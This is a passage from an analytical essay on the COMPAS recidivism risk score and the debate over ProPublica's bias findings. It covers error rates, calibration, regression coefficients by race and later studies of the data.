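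Equal predictive values are also weaker protection than Northpointe's defence implies. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how someone could cheat. Suppose 20 percent of each race reoffends and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. An official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the same information about white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. Every score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Such a score would rank white defendants badly, whereas ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked the two races about equally well (62.5 percent of pairs in the right order for white defendants, 62.3 for Black). Cheating this crude is therefore unlikely in Broward, but subtler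 versions are hard to rule out while the formula is secret.

ProPublica's reporters judged the score from the defendant's perspective. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be biased from that perspective even if it was unbiased from the sentencer's. Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates could lead to unequal sentences. If every defendant labeled higher-risk received exactly one extra year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not. Among reoffenders, the difference would be 2.4 months. The harm in Broward is less certain because judges did not apply the labels mechanically.

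Jeff Larson defended the finding along similar lines in August 2016, in an online exchange with Abe Gong, who posted as abegong (2016). Larson argued that agencies act on thresholds, so the errors at a threshold are what matter, and that Northpointe's own tables showed a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Gong replied that unequal false positives were neither necessary nor sufficient for statistical bias, meaning predictions that are systematically too high or too low, and that ProPublica had never defined bias. He asked whether Larson was alleging bias in that sense or unfairness in some other sense. Larson only told him to look more closely at the published articles. Gong's question deserved a better answer, because the error rates are much stronger evidence of unfair consequences than of miscalculated risk.

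False positive rates are also difficult to use as evidence of unfair treatment because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, they depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the decision rule. If two groups have the same base rate but one has more people at high risk, a single threshold will usually give that group a higher false positive rate. Equalising the rates then requires a different threshold for each race.

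"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) used ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants to estimate the effects of detaining equal shares of the Black and white defendants who would not reoffend violently. It assumed that a court would detain the 30 percent of defendants with the highest risk of violent reoffending, as estimated by the paper's own model. With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 32 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend violently and 14 percent of the white ones. Equalising these rates while still detaining 30 percent overall would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent, and 14 percent of those detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

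This is good evidence that equalizing error rates has a downside, but the figures depend on the study's assumptions and sample. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and detention as equally harmful to everyone, and it ignores long-term effects. The sample also included people rearrested for a violent crime within two years, but included everyone else only if they had spent two full years out of custody. A very similar rule inflated ProPublica's base rates.

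Chouldechova was more willing to give up equal predictive values. Keeping those values equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova therefore suggested that using a different cut-off for each group may be better, at least in some cases. ProPublica reported that when Chouldechova adjusted the COMPAS cut-offs to make the errors equally common, the predictive value stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants.

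A higher cut-off for Black defendants would wrongly label fewer of them higher-risk, but it would also label more of those who reoffend low-risk. If both of their error rates matched those of white defendants exactly, 384 fewer Black defendants would have a wrong higher-risk label and 375 more would have a wrong low-risk one, so the total number of errors would hardly change. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who reoffends, and on whether a court may openly use different cut-offs for different races. Broward officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used COMPAS in response to the investigation or the research.

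In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan argues that this debate is too narrow. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not committed might still be wrong, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Narayanan considers error rates useful as a sign that the larger system may discriminate, but opposes requiring a tool to satisfy any fairness measure. On that view, ProPublica was right to publish the gap, but it was a mistake to expect that choosing between two ratios would settle whether courts should use the score.

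## Whether race predicts the score once other factors are held constant

Black and white defendants in Broward differed in age, criminal record and how often police rearrested them, but a comparison of error rates ignores age and record. ProPublica therefore also ran regressions, which compare people who are alike on the recorded facts. It wrote in *Machine Bias* that this test "isolated the effect of race". ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score for reoffending, and 77 percent more likely to get one for violence.

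### How 0.477 became 45 percent

The main model is a logistic regression on 6,172 people. It estimates the odds that a defendant has a higher-risk score, meaning the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one. The baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend within two years. Each departure from that baseline adds a fixed amount, called a coefficient, to the logarithm of the odds. ProPublica published these coefficients, among others:

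| | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (the baseline man) | −1.526 | −2.243 |
| Black | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Hispanic | −0.428 | −0.064 |
| Female | 0.221 | −0.729 |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 3.146 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | −1.742 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | −0.164 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.934 |

A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher-risk score by e^0.477, or 1.61. The constant gives the baseline man odds of 0.217 to 1, which is a 17.9 percent chance of a higher-risk score. A Black man who is otherwise the same has odds of 0.350 to 1, or a 25.9 percent chance. The 61 percent increase in odds is therefore a 45 percent increase in probability.

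The 45 percent therefore applies to one kind of defendant and is not an average. If the same man is under 25, the chance of a higher score goes from 44.6 percent if he is white to 56.4 percent if he is Black, an increase of 27 percent. For a man aged 25 to 45 with five priors who did reoffend, it goes from 62 to 73 percent, an increase of 17 percent. For a man over 45 with no priors, the increase is 56 percent, but only from 5 to 8 percent. The model assumes that being Black multiplies everyone's odds by the same 1.61, so the relative increase shrinks as the starting chance grows. The gap in percentage points can still widen, as it does from 8 points for the baseline man to 12 for the man under 25.

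The racial gap in violence scores also depends on the baseline. The baseline white man has a 9.6 percent chance of a higher-risk violence score, and an otherwise identical Black man has a 17.0 percent chance, which is 77 percent higher. If both men are under 25, the chances are 71 and 83 percent, an increase of only 16 percent. Youth has a far larger effect than race in this model, since it alone raises the white man's chance from about 10 percent to 71 percent.

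The disparity is too large to be explained by sampling error. The race coefficient for the general score has a standard error of 0.069, which gives the odds ratio a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 1.8. This sample also includes the extra reoffenders Barenstein found, but they should affect this result less than they affected the base rates, because the model compares reoffenders with other reoffenders.

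### Whether the regression ran backwards

Northpointe called these models "reverse" regressions and said ProPublica had specified them wrongly and miscalculated the relative risks. The COMPAS score comes before any new arrest, so the usual test predicts the arrest from the score. ProPublica instead used the arrest to help explain the score. Flores and colleagues thought the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables.

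ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to getting a high score, not trying to predict who would reoffend, and that it had included later reoffending as a further control. That is a reasonable question, and a regression with the score as its outcome is a reasonable way to answer it. But ProPublica also used the regression to answer the complaint that it had ignored base rates, and the control is too weak for that purpose because whether police rearrested someone is a poor measure of how risky that person was beforehand.

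An analyst who holds reoffending constant can find a large gap between two groups' scores even when the score states everyone's risk correctly. In a hypothetical example, each person's risk is either 20 or 60 percent, and 50 of 100 people in the first group have the higher risk, compared with 20 of 100 in the second. Among people who go on to reoffend, the score would rate 75 percent of the first group and 43 percent of the second as high risk. Among people who do not, the shares would be 33 and 11 percent. ProPublica's other controls, such as age and prior offences, reduce this problem only as far as they capture the difference in risk between the groups.

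### What the race coefficient measures

COMPAS does not take race as an input. The regression's coefficient on race therefore reflects other factors that raise the score, differ between Black and white defendants, and are either missing from the regression or crudely measured in it.

ProPublica's regression did not control for several factors that go into the COMPAS score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that, according to Northpointe's documentation, the general score combines age, age at first arrest, and subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and schooling and work. The regression left out age at first arrest, and the data lack all 12 questionnaire items on schooling and work and all 10 on substance abuse. If Black defendants in Broward had first been arrested at younger ages, or had more trouble finding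 jobs, COMPAS would have given them higher scores, and the difference would have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

Whether such a difference is discrimination depends on what one thinks of the missing items. Someone who cares only about forecasting would accept a question about joblessness if the answer predicted arrest, while someone else could object that the score penalizes Black defendants for being poor. The regression cannot settle this. It does show that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same sex and age band with the same number of priors, the same level of charge and the same later record, but it falls well short of isolating the effect of race.

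### Attempts at a better comparison

Rudin and colleagues argued that the race coefficient might come from a mistaken assumption about how the score depends on age. They plotted defendants' raw COMPAS scores, the continuous numbers behind the 1-to-10 ranks, against age and examined the lower edge of the plotted points. People on that edge mostly had no criminal history before the current arrest, so age should account for nearly all of their score. If COMPAS used age as its documentation describes, the edge would be a straight line, but it bends. Along the edge, the general score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. The violence score falls much faster among the youngest, by 0.205 points a year until about 22.

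Critics concluded that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age. The published model made no such assumption, since it grouped age into three bands. A milder version of the objection holds, because the middle band treats defendants aged 25 and 45 as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so Black defendants within a band were probably younger on average. Part of the model's 0.477 coefficient for being Black may therefore reflect age rather than race.

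Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for their best method. They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. But overall prediction error is not a sensitive test of this. By a rough calculation, the improvement in the linear model is compatible with a racial gap of about 0.2 points, the same as the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33.

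More unsettlingly, they found that criminal history did not explain much of the remainder either, although Northpointe's guide describes it as the main basis of the risk scores. Their possible explanations include errors in the data and the score's reliance on questionnaire items that nobody outside the company can see, some of which are close to measures of social class.

Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age and predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. In their abstract, they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The gaps run in the same direction as those for COMPAS but are about half the size, as they acknowledge later in the paper. They add that a simple model using age and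 prior offences does match COMPAS. Because Black defendants in Broward are younger, a critic of COMPAS has to decide whether a court may count youth against a defendant at all. Rudin and colleagues thought that question would be much easier to debate with a published rule than with a secret one.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make the strongest claim in the other direction, that race "actually causes higher risk scores". They made Black defendants and everyone else comparable in three ways: by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people, by matching similar individuals, and by using a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data into similar groups. They report that the average Black person scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people.

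All three techniques assume that the data record every relevant difference between the groups. Weighting and matching cannot balance people on facts that nobody collected, so the missing questionnaire items are as much of a problem here as for ProPublica. The problem is worse in one respect, because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, such as sex, birth year, marital status and custody status, include no measure of past offences. Their 60,789 records also mix scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court, in roughly equal parts.

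The size of the effect is also doubtful. The outcome is the 1-to-10 score, which averages 3.58, and the estimates run from 0.12 to 0.19. If these are in score points, they equal 3 to 5 percent of the average. The same methods also yield an upward effect on Hispanic people's scores, but in ProPublica's regression, which does include prior offences, Hispanic defendants had lower odds of a higher-risk general score than white defendants.

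Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that AI models amplify the bias. They trained their own logistic regression on the data, and its predictions were more unequal than the original scores. They acknowledge that this tests common models, not COMPAS itself. The files contain scores COMPAS had already produced, so the experiment cannot show how much bias COMPAS added to the data its makers used.

### Whether the same score means the same risk

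The regressions so far test whether similar people get different scores. A second group of analyses tests whether Black and white defendants with the same score go on to have similar outcomes.

ProPublica tested whether the score performed differently by race using its survival model, which compares rates of reoffending while people are free. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants. For Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica called the difference between the ratios "almost statistically significant" (p = 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05) but still concluded that the score performed differently for the two races. It found no such difference for the violence score. Flores and colleagues objected that even trivial differences can pass the 0.05 threshold in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They would have required a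 threshold of 0.001 or, preferably, considered the size of the effect.

The two ratios have different starting points, because each compares people with low scorers of their own race. Putting everyone on one scale, with low-scoring white defendants as 1, gives these rates:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Medium score | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| High score | 3.61 | 3.95 |

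Black defendants have the higher reoffending rate at every score level. The ratio between high and low scorers' rates is smaller for Black defendants because low-scoring Black defendants reoffended more often than low-scoring white ones. ProPublica's own survival model therefore contradicts its claim that higher-scoring white defendants are more likely to reoffend than higher-scoring Black defendants, as do the predictive values. ProPublica said the claim held after correcting for age, sex and prior crimes, but its published interaction model includes only race and score.

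Critics could cite the same survival analysis, in which COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race. Flores and colleagues applied the usual standard for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score corresponds to different outcomes in different groups. In their sample, the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender) was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

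They then predicted rearrest. With only age and sex held constant, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of rearrest that white defendants had. Once they added the COMPAS score, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The score and the risk of rearrest also rose together at the same rate for both races. This is good evidence that a given general score meant nearly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, and it is compatible with ProPublica's regression. Both results would follow if COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores because of items that predict arrest but are missing from ProPublica's regression.

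The result for violent rearrest is less clear. The odds ratio for race fell from 1.57 to 1.24 when they added the score, and they called the remaining difference insignificant. But their published fit statistics imply a p-value of about 0.02 for adding race, which is significant at the conventional threshold but not at their stricter one. The remaining difference suggests that the score slightly understated the rate of violent rearrest among Black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica's critique implies.

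Flores and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rerun the survival models, that they could not say whether the findings held elsewhere, and that their article had not gone through blind peer review. They also noted that new arrests were their only outcome. This is the most important limit, because uneven policing would distort that measure. Their sample also includes the extra reoffenders Barenstein identified. Removing them widens the racial gap in predictive value, so the ratio of 1.09 may be somewhat too low.

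Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, examined the higher rearrest rate among low-scoring Black defendants by comparing how long Black and white defendants in the same risk category went before rearrest. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the race labels within each category many times and checked how often a gap as large appeared. They found no significant difference over short periods, but one emerged in the low-risk category after about nine months. It persisted when they compared people with identical scores on the 1-to-10 scale. The difference may have begun earlier and gone undetected until enough arrests had accumulated.

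Han and colleagues attribute the gap to circumstances outside the score, possibly including housing, jobs and social support. That interpretation depends on their model's assumption that race does not itself affect how soon someone reoffends, given the person's circumstances and risk category. Under that assumption, any remaining gap must come from circumstances, but the data do not show which ones. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern even if low-scoring Black and white defendants behaved alike.
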